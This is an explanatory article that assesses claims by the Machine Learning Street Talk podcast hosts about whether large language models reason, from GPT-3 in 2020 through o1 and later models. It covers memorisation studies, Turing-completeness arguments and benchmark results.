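# What the hosts of Machine Learning Street Talk said about AI reasoning and AGI, 2020–2025

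## Who are the hosts, and what did they say about language models before the first reasoning models?

Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST) is a technical podcast and YouTube channel about artificial intelligence, run by Tim Scarfe and Keith Duggar. Both have doctorates, Duggar's from MIT. In the early years, Yannic Kilcher, who explains machine-learning papers on his own YouTube channel, regularly joined them. The show started in 2020. Its first episode was about POET, an algorithm that invents its own training problems, according to the January 2021 episode with Kenneth Stanley, one of POET's creators.

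The hosts have promoted the show partly as a place to avoid hype. They promised in an early blurb to avoid it "where possible", and in a later one, printed above Machine Learning Street Talk's *#53 Quantum Natural Language Processing* (2021), they promised "the hype surgically removed". Between 2020 and 2025, Scarfe and Duggar often argued that large language models do not reason, and that talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI, usually defined as AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks) went beyond the evidence.

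A large language model, or LLM, is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text. GPT-3, an LLM that OpenAI announced in May 2020, had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and could take in 2,048 tokens (words or bits of words) at a time. Users could give it a new task without retraining it. They typed a few worked examples followed by an unfinished one, and GPT-3 continued the pattern. Sometimes it produced a correct translation or sum, and people began to argue about what that meant.

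Part of the disagreement is over the word "reasoning", which has two senses. In the performance sense, a system reasons if it reliably solves new problems that need several dependent steps, whatever happens inside it. In the process sense, it reasons only if it reaches its answers by a particular kind of inner procedure, such as valid inference. If a model is asked for 23 times 18 and prints 414, the correct answer doesn't show whether the model multiplied or recalled a line of training text. A long run of correct answers to problems that nobody had written down before would at least rule out plain recall, so performance is still some evidence about process.

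### Whose claim is it?

Much of what people remember the hosts saying was said by someone else. For example, Machine Learning Street Talk's *CHATGPT DOESN'T REASON!* (2024) is an interview with the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati. It went up on YouTube on 29 July 2024 with "Top scientist bombshell" in brackets after the title, and the show later renamed it *Do you think that ChatGPT can reason?*. The audio edition, Machine Learning Street Talk's *Prof. Subbarao Kambhampati* (2024), was subtitled "LLMs don't reason, they memorize".

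The same recording was released under two flat assertions and a question, none of which shows what a host himself believed. Scarfe was interviewing Kambhampati, whose thesis was milder than either assertion. Kambhampati argued that LLMs are useful, above all for creative work, but have fundamental limits in logical reasoning and cannot guarantee correct outputs, so engineers should pair them with external programs that check the answers. One viewer objected in a comment on the video that people would read the title as "doesn't reason at all" when the real claim was "doesn't reason very well".

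For that reason, a host's own words count most. Show notes come next, since the show publishes them, though usually without naming the writer. Titles and guests' opinions count least. Chapter titles can mislead because they name a topic without giving the conclusion, and by 2024 the hosts did not always write them. In the audio notes to the Kambhampati interview, the show apologised for errors in the chapter list "due to LLM hallucination".

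Each claim is then scored twice, once as a description of the models of its day and once as a forecast of how far the whole approach can go. The possible scores are "held up", "overtaken", and "too vague to test". A sentence like "LLMs don't reason" needs both scores because it describes those models and also suggests a forecast, and in 2020 someone could be right about the first and wrong about the second.

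### GPT-3, June to November 2020

Machine Learning Street Talk released its episode *OpenAI GPT-3* on 6 June 2020, little more than a week after OpenAI's paper. The panelists were Scarfe, Kilcher and Connor Shorten, another early regular; Duggar was absent. The panel spent five minutes on "Is GPT-3 reasoning?", eight on "Can GPT-3 do math?" and nearly ten on "Memorization machines". The episode already raised the issues in the later dispute, but as questions, which can't be scored as right or wrong.

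The notes contain one unqualified statement about GPT-3's abilities, which is that language modelling at this scale can perform many tasks without fine-tuning (extra training for each task). The show's record on LLMs begins with this optimistic claim, which proved correct both as a description of GPT-3 and as a forecast.

On 7 September, in Machine Learning Street Talk's *UK Algoshambles, Neuralink, GPT-3 and Intelligence* (2020), Scarfe, Duggar and Kilcher spent seventeen minutes on what François Chollet had told another podcaster, Lex Fridman, about GPT-3. Chollet designed ARC, a set of visual puzzles meant to be unsolvable by memorisation. Nine days later Scarfe and Duggar recorded as a pair. In Machine Learning Street Talk's *Explainability, Reasoning, Priors and GPT-3* (2020), they worked through articles by Gary Marcus and Walid Saba, both critics of deep learning, and spent nine minutes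 on "Can NNs reason at all?", a question about neural networks in general, not just GPT-3. The articles leaned sceptical, which hints at the hosts' own views but is too vague to test.

Machine Learning Street Talk's *#029 GPT-3, Prompt Engineering, Trading, AI Alignment, Intelligence* (8 November 2020) has a thirteen-minute chapter called "GPT-3, we have changed our minds". Scarfe, Duggar, Kilcher and the researcher Connor Leahy were on the panel. The title doesn't specify which of them changed their minds, or in which direction. The next chapter is about whether prompt engineering, the craft of wording inputs for a model, is a new form of software development, and the notes to their first interview with Saba mention "the incredible power of GPT-3" to do tasks from a few examples. Both suggest that the change was in GPT-3's favour. This is probably the earliest change of mind on the show's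 record, but the evidence is only chapter titles and notes.

Three weeks later, on 28 November 2020, Machine Learning Street Talk released *We Got Access To GPT-3!*, a YouTube episode of nearly four hours with Marcus, Saba and Leahy as guests. The audio edition, *#031 WE GOT ACCESS TO GPT-3!*, is much shorter and leaves out the experiments, so many podcast listeners heard only the opinions.

After early demonstrations of sorting in Python, character analogies and a substitution cipher, the hosts spent about thirty-six minutes on eighteen chapters of "GPT-3 trials". In the best known, the model is given the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big" and has to work out what "it" refers to. Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase but leaves the grammar the same. Researchers designed such pairs, called Winograd schemas, to require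 common sense where word statistics would fail. The other trials included a "database prompt", which came up three times, a "red shirts reasoning challenge" and binary encoding.

The chapter list gives the tests and their running times but not GPT-3's answers, so it can't be used to score the model. Even with the answers, two minutes per test is enough for a demonstration but not a measurement. *GPT-3* (2020), a blog post from that July on how prompts change output, described a known problem with testing GPT-3 by hand, which is that a failure shows that the prompt didn't work but leaves open whether the model can do the task.

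Better evidence on the GPT-3 of that year comes from one of the guests. Marcus and Davis (2020) reported major problems in every domain of reasoning and comprehension they tried. OpenAI had refused them access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the trials for them. He ran nearly all of them at two settings, one that always returned the most likely continuation and one that allowed some randomness. Marcus and Davis published all 157 trials in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* and called the sample small. Still, anyone who said in November 2020 that GPT-3 could not reason reliably, in the performance sense, was right.

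Scarfe and Duggar discussed the difference between pattern matching and reasoning, but the written sources are too vague to show which of the two each of them thought GPT-3 was doing. That would have to be checked in the recording. The episode's last chapter lists concluding statements from Saba, Scarfe and Kilcher, but not Duggar. He appears in earlier chapters on why people use machine learning at all ("because we cant write code to do the same thing") and on what pattern recognition and understanding are. The blogger Bill Benzon, who evidently listened to this episode, recommended Scarfe and Duggar's discussion in New Savanna's *What's up with GPT-3, neural nets, and machine learning?* (2020).

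Some of the tests quickly became outdated. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, which the show listed among its references by March 2022, reports that language models could solve problems like the one about the trophy and the suitcase. In 2024 a viewer of the Kambhampati interview reported that Anthropic's Claude had decoded a biography encoded at three different letter shifts, without being told the shift. The report is anecdotal, but anyone could repeat the test.

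### Leahy's case against "it just memorises"

The hosts gave the opposing view ample time. By the chapter times, Leahy got fifty-eight minutes of the special, more than Marcus and Saba combined. He had helped found EleutherAI, a group of volunteers who wanted to build an open copy of GPT-3.

Leahy's main argument against the claim that deep learning is just memorisation is recorded in a forum paraphrase, *Common Deep Learning Critique "It's just memorization"*. He said that a year earlier he too had believed that bigger models just memorised more. Then he read the GPT-3 paper and noticed that training had not made even one full pass over the data. Most of the text had been used only once, yet GPT-3 had learned about topics that, by his account, it could not have encountered more than once. He concluded that it must be able to learn a whole concept from a single exposure, which critics had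 said deep learning could not do.

He made the wider case the next year in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 033*. He said GPT-3 had nearly the same design as GPT-2 but was about a hundred times larger, and that the added size alone had given it skills nobody had engineered. He also said performance rose smoothly with model size, data and computing power across roughly four orders of magnitude. He acknowledged that part of his confidence was a hunch and that nobody knew how neural networks work inside.

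The first argument is weaker than it sounds, because a model that reads each document once can still see the same fact many times. If a multiplication table appears on ten thousand web pages, a model can memorise it in a single pass through the data. The scaling argument is stronger because it leads to a prediction, that larger models should keep improving. They did, as Leahy forecast, so GPT-3's failures did not mark the limit of the method.

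A chapter in Leahy's part of the special is titled "pattern matching is Turing complete", roughly the claim that matching patterns is enough for any computation. Duggar later argued against this sort of claim when he discussed what language models can compute.

### 2021 and 2022: "only … because they memorise"

The show's notes grew more sceptical over the next eighteen months. Duggar and Scarfe moderated a panel on 8 July 2021, with Saba among the guests. According to the notes for that episode, data-driven methods were to blame for "disappointing progress in conversational agents", language understanding and self-driving cars. This was a fair description of the chatbots that people could use in mid-2021, but as a forecast it held only until OpenAI released ChatGPT about sixteen months later.

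The most categorical statement came on 7 April 2022, in the notes to episode 73, an interview with Yasaman Razeghi and Sameer Singh of the University of California, Irvine. According to the notes, Razeghi had shown "comprehensively" that LLMs "only perform well on reasoning tasks because they memorise the dataset". The notes are unsigned and don't name Duggar. Scarfe is the most likely author, because the notes to episode 62 contain the phrase "myself, Dr. Tim Scarfe". The guests' university posted a copy of the episode 73 notes, Machine Learning Street Talk's *#73*, on its own website and kept the word "only".

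OpenAI had reported that GPT-3 got 76.9% of two-digit additions right with no examples in the prompt. It might have been doing arithmetic or repeating sums from its training text. To find out, researchers needed to count how often each number occurred in that text, but OpenAI had not released it. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, therefore studied three smaller open models from Leahy's group, EleutherAI. The largest was GPT-J, with six billion parameters. EleutherAI had trained all three on the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of text in which the team could count how often each number appeared.

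The model is asked to multiply a number such as 23 by every number from 1 to 50, and its accuracy is recorded. This is repeated for all the first numbers below 100, which are then ranked by how often they appear in the Pile. The "performance gap" is the accuracy on the most common tenth minus the accuracy on the rarest tenth. A model that had properly learned to multiply should show a gap near zero, because multiplying by 23 is no harder than multiplying by 24.

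| GPT-J's task | Examples in prompt | Accuracy | Performance gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 2 | 35.9% | 77.6 points |
| Multiplication | 16 | 40.9% | 73.3 points |
| Addition | 2 | 88.2% | 16.8 points |
| Addition | 4 | 91.4% | 15.0 points |

GPT-J could multiply numbers that were common in its training data but mostly failed with rarer ones, even though those had still appeared millions of times. The gap grew to 89.9 points when the team counted how often a number appeared within a few words of the right answer, as would be expected if the model were recalling answers.

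On addition, by contrast, GPT-J got 91.4% right with four examples in the prompt, and the gap between the most common numbers and the rarest tenth was 15 points. Frequency helped, but if the model did at least as well on the most common numbers as it did on average, it still got the rarest tenth right at least 76% of the time. When converting decades to years, which only means adding a zero, GPT-J was nearly perfect with eight examples, and the gap almost vanished. Razeghi and colleagues thought the model had probably generalised there, though they acknowledged that they might have been counting the wrong thing.

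These findings don't support "only". The study found a correlation, very strong in one task and modest in another. It can't distinguish a model that recalls answers from one that has learned an unreliable procedure that works better on familiar inputs, since both would show a gap. The good score on addition doesn't rule out recall either, because sums this small are common on the web. The team concluded that the results "raise the question" of how far models generalise beyond their training data, but the show's notes treated that question as answered.

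The figures are also relevant to the hosts' 2020 experiments. GPT-J got 1.6% of additions right with no examples in the prompt and 88.2% with two. Someone who tested it manually without examples would have wrongly concluded that it could not add.

The April 2022 claim was partly right. Models of GPT-J's class did rely heavily on familiar numbers, and benchmark scores that ignored this were hard to interpret, but the word "only" went beyond the claim's evidence even when the show published it. As a forecast about LLMs, the claim no longer holds, because the reasoning models that began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024 solve problems too new for recall to explain. In the same notes, the show complained that OpenAI should have done this analysis "in the first place". That complaint holds up better, since OpenAI had the data and outsiders did not. A third remark, that the field was "failing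 to make any progress" in natural language understanding, was doubtful at the time, a month after the show had cited the Winograd paper, and looked worse by the end of the year.

The idea of memorisation came up throughout the spring. Saba returned to the show in March 2022 and compared statistical language models to memorising infinity with a large hashtable, or lookup table, which is impossible because a finite table can't hold endless possible sentences. A week after the Razeghi interview, Scarfe's guest was Andrew Lampinen of DeepMind, and one chapter was about whether a robot that ran on a hashtable of Lampinen's responses would be intelligent. This question is purely about the process sense of reasoning, because the robot would give all the right answers by design. It is a good philosophical question, but no test of performance could overturn the claim that such a robot isn't intelligent.

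OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. The show's notes from this period again mostly give the guests' opinions, with no host's verdict on either model. When Scarfe interviewed the philosopher Daniel Dennett in June 2023, for instance, the notes gave Dennett's views, which concerned "counterfeit people" more than reasoning. By July 2024 the memorisation charge had returned in a blunter form, in the audio subtitle of the Kambhampati interview. The subtitle said that LLMs don't reason, whereas the April 2022 notes had acknowledged that they perform well on reasoning tasks. OpenAI released o1-preview about six weeks after the interview.

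## Does the argument from Turing machines show that language models cannot reason?

In September and October 2024, Duggar based his argument against LLM reasoning on computability theory rather than memorisation. Computability theory is the branch of mathematics about which problems a machine can solve at all. If such an argument works, it is stronger than any test result because it applies to every future model of the same type, however well trained.

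He made the case three times in about a month. In the hosts' September conversation about o1-preview, Machine Learning Street Talk has an eight-minute chapter called "Neural Networks vs. Turing Machines". On 8 October he defended the argument on Doom Debates, a podcast in which Liron Shapira warns of human extinction from AI. Three days later he returned to it with Scarfe. The notes to these recordings give topics and times but hardly any of Duggar's wording, so the following is a reconstruction:

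1. An LLM has a fixed context window (the largest amount of text it can take into account at once) and stores its internal numbers with fixed precision.
2. It is therefore equivalent to a finite-state automaton, an abstract machine with a fixed number of states and no further memory.
3. Some problems need memory that grows with the input, without any upper limit.
4. So there are procedures that an LLM cannot carry out in general, although a Turing machine can.

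Duggar also claimed that training cannot in practice find Turing-complete programs. This is a claim about learning, and it could be true even if an LLM had unlimited memory.

### Two states for parity, no fixed number for brackets

An automaton with two states, Even and Odd, can tell whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s. It starts in Even, switches state at every 1 and stays put at every 0. On 1011 it moves to Odd, stays there, moves back to Even and finishes in Odd, so the answer is no. It would still need only two states if the string were a billion symbols long.

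Checking that brackets match is harder. Suppose an automaton with 100 states could do it for any depth of nesting. There are 101 possible strings of zero to 100 opening brackets, so at least two of them must leave the automaton in the same state. If those two have 7 and 12 brackets, adding 7 closing brackets to each balances the first string but not the second. The automaton gives the same answer to both, because it was in the same state and then read the same symbols. An automaton with more states, even a trillion, would fail in the same way at a greater depth.

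A Turing machine also has a finite set of rules, but it can read and write on an unlimited tape, one cell at a time. It can find the first closing bracket, cross it out, then go back to the nearest uncrossed opening bracket and cross that out too. If it can repeat this until no brackets remain, they matched. It needs more tape for deeper nesting, but the rules stay the same.

Some Turing machines, called universal, can simulate any other Turing machine. A system with this ability is Turing complete. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) informally defines Turing completeness as the ability to do whatever a computer program can do, given enough time and memory.

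Duggar's first two steps are correct. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) states the same result for any deterministic language model that reads text of bounded length. The next token depends only on the text in the window, so that text acts as the state and the trained parameters act as the rules. A model that picks its tokens at random is a probabilistic automaton with the same memory limit. The condition about precision matters because a single number with unlimited digits could store an unlimited list, one entry per digit.

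### How big is the limit?

GPT-3 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a window of 2,048 tokens, so the window can be filled in 50,257^2,048 ways, or about 10^9,628. The observable universe has about 10^80 atoms. An automaton with 10^9,628 states could in principle check brackets nested almost that deep, and nobody will ever write down such a string. The number of states is finite, as the argument requires, but it sets no practical limit by itself.

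The argument from Turing machines also doesn't explain the mistakes that made people doubt LLMs in the first place. The multiplication test that Razeghi and colleagues gave GPT-J had at most 5,000 different problems. A finite-state automaton could answer them all with a small lookup table, but GPT-J got most of them wrong. It failed because of what it had or hadn't learned, not because of any limit from computability theory.

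### The debate with Shapira

Shapira had already answered the hosts twice on his own show, on 18 and 25 September. According to the notes to the October debate, the dispute was over whether Duggar's distinction is "useful for understanding limitations of current LLMs", which is a different question from whether it is correct.

A chapter called "Liron Concedes on a Point!" begins five minutes after the start of one called "Are LLMs Turing Machines?". The point he conceded isn't in the notes. The next chapter is "Do We Need >1MB of Context?", so he probably conceded that an LLM with a fixed context window is not strictly a Turing machine, then questioned whether this matters. This is a guess based on the chapter order, and only the recording can confirm it.

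A megabyte is eight million bits, enough for about 10^2,400,000 different states. It can hold more plain English text than most novels contain. That is a lot of working space for one chain of reasoning, but it isn't enough for every task, since the source code of a large program can run to many megabytes. Programmers can't hold that much code in mind either, so they look things up as they work.

One chapter is about whether Terence Tao, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, is a Turing machine. If his brain can hold only a limited amount of information, he isn't one without pencil and paper. With unlimited paper, he can follow any program that a Turing machine can, and Turing modelled his machine on a person calculating by hand. A laptop is in the same position because its memory is also finite. If finite memory ruled out reasoning, Tao couldn't reason without pencil and paper.

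Duggar's side can reply that people call laptops Turing complete because anyone can add memory and run the same program on a bigger input. The label fits an LLM only if it has learned a procedure that would keep working with a longer context window, and the fact that brains are finite doesn't show that it has learned one.

Factoring took up fifteen minutes of the debate, more than any other part of the computability dispute. To factor 8,051, one can try 2, 3, 5 and so on until 83 divides it, leaving 97. One needs to store only the number, the current divisor and the working for a single division, so the memory required grows in proportion to the number of digits. The time grows much faster, since every two extra digits multiply the possible divisors by about ten. A hard 600-digit number would fit in GPT-3's window, but no publicly known method would let an ordinary computer factor it in a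 human lifetime. The main obstacle to factoring large numbers is therefore time, which limits a Turing machine too.

If an LLM writes out every failed division, the text eventually fills its context window and the original number is no longer in it. A person would copy the number onto a fresh sheet and continue. Whether an LLM could do the equivalent depends on how much of its earlier text it needs to keep.

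### What changes when the memory can grow

Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, answer this exactly. They consider a transformer, the type of neural network behind LLMs, with a fixed number of parameters and fixed precision. It may write a chain of thought (intermediate text before the final answer) of any length. For inputs of length n, they give it a window of length proportional to s(n), where s(n) is at least n. They prove that it can then solve exactly the yes-or-no problems that a Turing machine can solve with a tape of that length:

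WINDOW[s(n)] = SPACE[s(n)]

The proof treats the window as a queue. Each token stands for one cell of the tape and records the simulated machine's state. The transformer reads the oldest token and writes an updated one at the other end, so the whole tape passes through the window repeatedly. The window has to be as long as the tape, but it doesn't have to hold the full history of the calculation.

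This can be slow, because one step of the Turing machine may take on the order of s(n) tokens, as *Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (2025) points out. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* reduces that to the order of s(n)^(1/k)/L, where L is how many times the network loops over its internal values and k is a whole number that can be higher in a larger network. With a tape of a million cells, k = 2 and L = 1, the number of tokens per step falls from a million to about a thousand, ignoring constant factors.

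Li and Wang equate a transformer's context window with a Turing machine's tape, which supports Duggar as much as it supports his critics. A transformer is Turing complete if its window can grow, but one with a fixed window is equivalent to a Turing machine with a fixed tape, which is a finite-state automaton.

Chain of thought is therefore not enough by itself. Nowak, Svete and colleagues made the conditions explicit in *On the Representational Capacity of Neural Language Models with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* in June 2024, three months before Duggar's first recording. They compare language models with probabilistic Turing machines, which choose each step at random with set odds. They prove that for every such machine, some transformer with chain of thought produces the same outputs with the same probabilities, once a simple filter has removed the intermediate text.

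Their theorem requires unbounded precision. The number of bits in the transformer's internal values must grow with the logarithm of the number of steps, because the network must keep track of its position in an ever longer text. This growth is slow, since multiplying the number of steps by a million adds on the order of twenty bits. But real models normally use fixed precision, and Nowak and colleagues call their assumption unrealistic in practice. They also prove that recurrent networks, an older design, remain equivalent to probabilistic finite-state automata at constant precision, even with chain of thought.

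Schuurmans connected a trained Google model, Flan-U-PaLM 540B, to an external memory. Without changing the model's weights, he used prompts to make it simulate a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols. The software between the model and the memory did only simple text matching, so that it couldn't be a universal computer by itself. To prove that the simulation was faithful, he checked all 29 situations in which the model had to produce an instruction.

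Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) went further in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, published in October, the month of the debate. They did without the separate memory, and instead appended each output of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to a growing string and moved a small window along it. They reduced a universal Turing machine to 2,027 rules and confirmed that Gemini, given one fixed set of instructions, applied every rule correctly. They describe the model as "unaided", which slightly overstates the case because the string can grow without limit and something outside the window has to store it.

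Adding a notebook changes the system being judged, and Duggar could fairly say that the result is not the model he was talking about. The latest theorem supports the same distinction. In *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove that a single fixed transformer with finite precision cannot do arithmetic on inputs of every length, even with chain of thought. Li and Wang reach a different answer because they let the window grow and adjust how the network encodes positions to match. Qiao and colleagues keep a standard position encoding at fixed precision, which starts to repeat on long enough inputs.

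They also found a problem with infinite precision. In their model, changing one earlier token in an input of length n shifts the final output by at most a constant times (ln n)^(L−1)/n, where L is now the number of layers. This bound shrinks towards zero as n grows, so in a very long addition problem, changing a single digit has almost no influence on the next token, even when it should change the answer. But an agent built from finite-precision transformers, a memory and simple tools is Turing complete, so Duggar's conclusion does not apply to it.

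### Can training find the programs?

These proofs mostly show that suitable parameters exist, but training might never find them. Duggar's further claim is about whether training can find them. The debate included nine minutes on "Training LLMs with Turing-Complete Feedback", and the notes to the 11 October episode mention the "challenges" of training Turing-complete systems, which is weaker than saying it cannot be done.

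The notes don't give his reasons, but the difficulty is well known. Training changes a network's parameters in small steps that reduce its errors, which works best when slightly better parameters give slightly better answers. Programs with loops often don't behave this way, because changing one instruction can make a correct program run forever. Turing proved that no general method can tell which programs will stop.

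Theorists agree that there is a gap between what transformers can express and what they can learn. Nowak and colleagues do not claim that training could produce the networks in their proofs. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) calls the gap "substantial", but it also proves that training can teach a transformer to reason step by step on problems longer than its training examples. The proof applies to a formal setting, but it counts against any claim that this kind of learning is impossible in principle.

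Both of the Google models in these experiments came from ordinary training. Schuurmans couldn't get Flan-U-PaLM to handle "if-then-else" instructions reliably, and some other models failed altogether. Gemini's success with 2,027 rules less than two years later suggests that training had improved the ability to follow a program exactly. But people wrote the program in both experiments, so neither shows a model discovering a universal procedure by itself. Duggar's claim therefore still holds as a description of the difficulty. As a forecast, it is too vague to test until someone specifies which programs a model must run and how reliably.

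### Which version is valid?

Duggar returned to the argument after the debate. The episode recorded on 11 October includes half an hour on it, with about seven minutes on finite-state automata and Turing machines and four on training. The longest chapter, at eleven minutes, covers hybrid systems and new approaches to programming. If "hybrid" means an LLM combined with conventional software and memory, this is the remedy implied by the theorems. A later episode on tensor logic, a language for combining neural networks with logical rules, includes an eleven-minute segment listed as "Turing Completeness Debate".

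The argument is valid only in a narrow form. An LLM with a fixed context window, fixed precision and no outside storage cannot correctly carry out a procedure on inputs of every length if the memory the procedure needs grows without limit. This will also be true of any later model with the same restrictions, but the argument does not apply to LLMs that can save and retrieve text.

That implies that LLMs don't reason only if reasoning requires the ability to run such procedures on inputs of every length. Reasoning in the performance sense doesn't require this, because a problem with twenty dependent steps needs only a finite amount of memory. Reasoning in the process sense doesn't either, because a finite machine can use valid rules to check every line of a short proof.

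Turing completeness isn't sufficient for reasoning, either. The 15-state machine that Schuurmans simulated is universal, but few people would say it reasons. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini conjecture that almost any language model with random, untrained parameters is also a universal computer. They call the idea extreme and haven't proved it. If they are right, a model can have the computing power that Duggar said was missing and still produce gibberish.

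## What did the hosts conclude about o1, and what have later models done?

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely used reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. A reasoning model is an LLM trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts) to write a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI said this training taught o1 to correct its own mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and change approach when stuck. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the programmer Simon Willison reluctantly accepted the word "reasoning", because he thought it had no robust definition for LLMs.

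Scarfe and Duggar responded within days, releasing their episode *Is o1-preview reasoning?* by 18 September, when Shapira published his reply. According to the episode notes, they "critically analyse claims about AI reasoning" and stress human oversight throughout. That shows scepticism about the claims made for o1, but not a conclusion about the model itself. They spent eight minutes on "What is Reasoning?" and five on chain-of-thought prompting, but the notes don't give either host's definition of reasoning or view of chain of thought. They had just spent eleven minutes on the limits of computation, so Duggar at least may have had the process sense in mind. The show cut about an hour from the public version and put the full conversation on Patreon.

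Two chapters covered AI coding, including one on its "strengths and limitations". The advice to keep a human in charge was sound for the models of the day, but it is too vague to test as a forecast because it would apply to any model that sometimes makes mistakes. Coding agents have transformed software engineering since the autumn of 2025, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, published in July 2026. Ordinary software often guides these agents and checks their output, so people no longer provide all of the oversight.

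### Duggar's pillar puzzle

The hosts spent twenty minutes testing o1-preview on a logic puzzle about a pillar with four holes. The notes to Duggar's October debate on Doom Debates link to this part of the recording and describe the puzzle as a brain teaser "that LLMs can't solve yet". So o1-preview evidently failed, though the notes don't include its answer.

They don't give the rules either, but the description fits the four glasses puzzle, which Martin Gardner published in *Scientific American* in 1979. In a pillar version, four evenly spaced holes each hide a switch that is up or down. A player reaches into any two holes, feels the switches and flips one, both or neither. The pillar then spins, so the player loses track of which holes were which. A light comes on when all four switches match. The task is to find a method that always works within five turns:

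1. Reach into two opposite holes and set both switches up.
2. Reach into two neighbouring holes and set both up. At least three switches are now up, so if the light stays off, the fourth is down.
3. Reach into two opposite holes. If one switch is down, flip it up and the light comes on. If both are up, set one down. The two down switches are now neighbours.
4. Reach into two neighbouring holes and flip both switches. If they matched each other beforehand, all four now match. If they didn't, the two down switches are now opposite each other.
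5. Reach into two opposite holes and flip both switches. All four now match.

The third turn is the difficult one. A player who keeps setting switches up might never reach the last one, so the player has to set a switch down on purpose, which looks like a step backwards. Finding that move requires keeping track of every arrangement that is still possible, so the puzzle is a reasonable test of multi-step reasoning.

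The puzzle is a weaker test of novelty because the solution to the glasses version has been in print for decades, so a model could recall it. Failure would be more informative, since it would suggest that the model couldn't apply a published solution to a puzzle with a different story. But this was only one puzzle and one model. In the same month, Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability* described the o1 models as hard to stump. The claim "can't solve yet" would be easy to check on a newer model, but there is no known dated rerun, so it can't yet be scored as a forecast.

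### Shapira's reply and the 2025 interview

Shapira's reply lasted just over two hours. Its notes list headings but not his arguments. He spent less than four minutes on Turing machines and almost seventeen on complexity theory, which studies how the time and memory a problem needs grow with its size. He then spent twenty minutes on "Reasoning" and more than twenty-three on "The Argument Against LLMs' Reasoning". In the introduction, he asked what reasoning "ACTUALLY" means. The notes to his follow-up a week later link to an essay on the problem with arguing "by definition".

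So his main objection was probably that the hosts had defined reasoning in a way that excluded LLMs without showing what the models couldn't do. This would fit the October debate, where he questioned whether Duggar's distinction was useful. But the follow-up covered several other disputes, including one about how to define creativity, so the essay may have been meant for someone else.

Scarfe returned to o1 in *Do o1 models search?*, an interview with Kambhampati released on 23 January 2025. Kambhampati thought that o1 probably learned by reinforcement learning, much as DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo had. He also discussed its "fractal intelligence", meaning that it can work brilliantly on one problem and fail unpredictably on another. Users had to pay for reasoning text that OpenAI kept hidden.

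By then Kambhampati's group had tested o1-preview on Blocksworld, a planning task in which a model must work out how to rearrange stacks of blocks. In the obfuscated version, unfamiliar names replace the usual ones but the logic stays the same. *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* (2024) summarises the results:

| Blocksworld version | Best earlier LLM | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57.6% | 97.8% |
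| Obfuscated | 4.3% | 52.8% |

o1-preview scored above 50% on the obfuscated problems. Recall of familiar wording can't explain that score, because a model that depended entirely on such wording should have failed almost all of them. But familiar wording still helped o1-preview a great deal, so it hadn't fully mastered the procedure, which should have let it do equally well on both versions.

The same post describes how its author's view changed. In June 2024, the author named three results as the best evidence against general reasoning in LLMs. Four months later, the author considered all three much weaker evidence and raised from 65% to 80% the probability that current methods, with added tools, would produce original AI research. One of the three was performance on Chollet's ARC puzzles, where o1-preview scored 21.2% and GPT-4o 9%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which isn't a reasoning model,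 also reached 21%.

The notes to the hosts' o1 episodes contain no comparable statement. The January title is softer than the subtitle of the July 2024 interview, but that doesn't show Scarfe changed his mind. The notes don't include his own verdict on o1, or either host's opinion of its successor o3, later ARC results or coding agents. Either host may have stated a change of mind later in 2025, but checking this would require that year's recordings.

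### What the newer models solved

Ernest Davis, who had documented GPT-3's failures with Gary Marcus in 2020, tested o1-preview in the weeks after its release. *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems* (Davis, 2024) used 105 problems that Davis and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had written for an earlier test of GPT-4, in which GPT-4 could write and run code. The table shows how many answers were completely right.

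| Problem set | GPT-4 with code, 2023 | o1-preview, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary numerical (32) | 10 | 24 |
| Calculation-free (53) | 31 | 48 |
| Motivated numerical (20) | 12 | 18 |
| Total (105) | 53 | 90 |

Davis's lists of errors don't quite match his totals, so the true score may be a few points lower. The answers had also been online for a year, though he doubted this made much difference. He compared o1-preview to a strong mathematics or physics student with Wikipedia and a calculator. So in the performance sense, "LLMs don't reason" was out of date for the best models less than two months after the July interview.

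Most of the remaining errors involved spatial reasoning. When asked what an astronaut on the far side of the moon would see when looking towards the earth, o1-preview did not account for the moon blocking the view.

o1-preview also got some answers right with a method that doesn't always work. When asked whether a route through three cities ran clockwise, it put their coordinates into a formula for areas on a flat map. Davis tried three of the twelve questions of this kind and assumed that it would get the rest right. He pointed out that the method would fail for a route from San Francisco to Tokyo to Perth, which crosses the edge of the map. He couldn't tell whether the model had found the method in its training text or put it together from others.

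The next year, models from OpenAI and Google performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July and the International Collegiate Programming Contest in September (Willison, 2025). Contest problems are new but often rely on familiar techniques, so a critic could still argue that the models were adapting solutions to similar problems.

That argument is harder to make about open research problems. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and he conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than n. In May 2026 an OpenAI reasoning model disproved this unit distance conjecture by showing that some arrangements of points have more such pairs than it allows. The model couldn't have recalled the proof from its training text, because nobody had found one.

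Mathematicians can also check the proof, which matters because a model that only imitated the style of mathematics could produce a convincing page with a false step. In a valid proof, every step has to follow, including the new ones.

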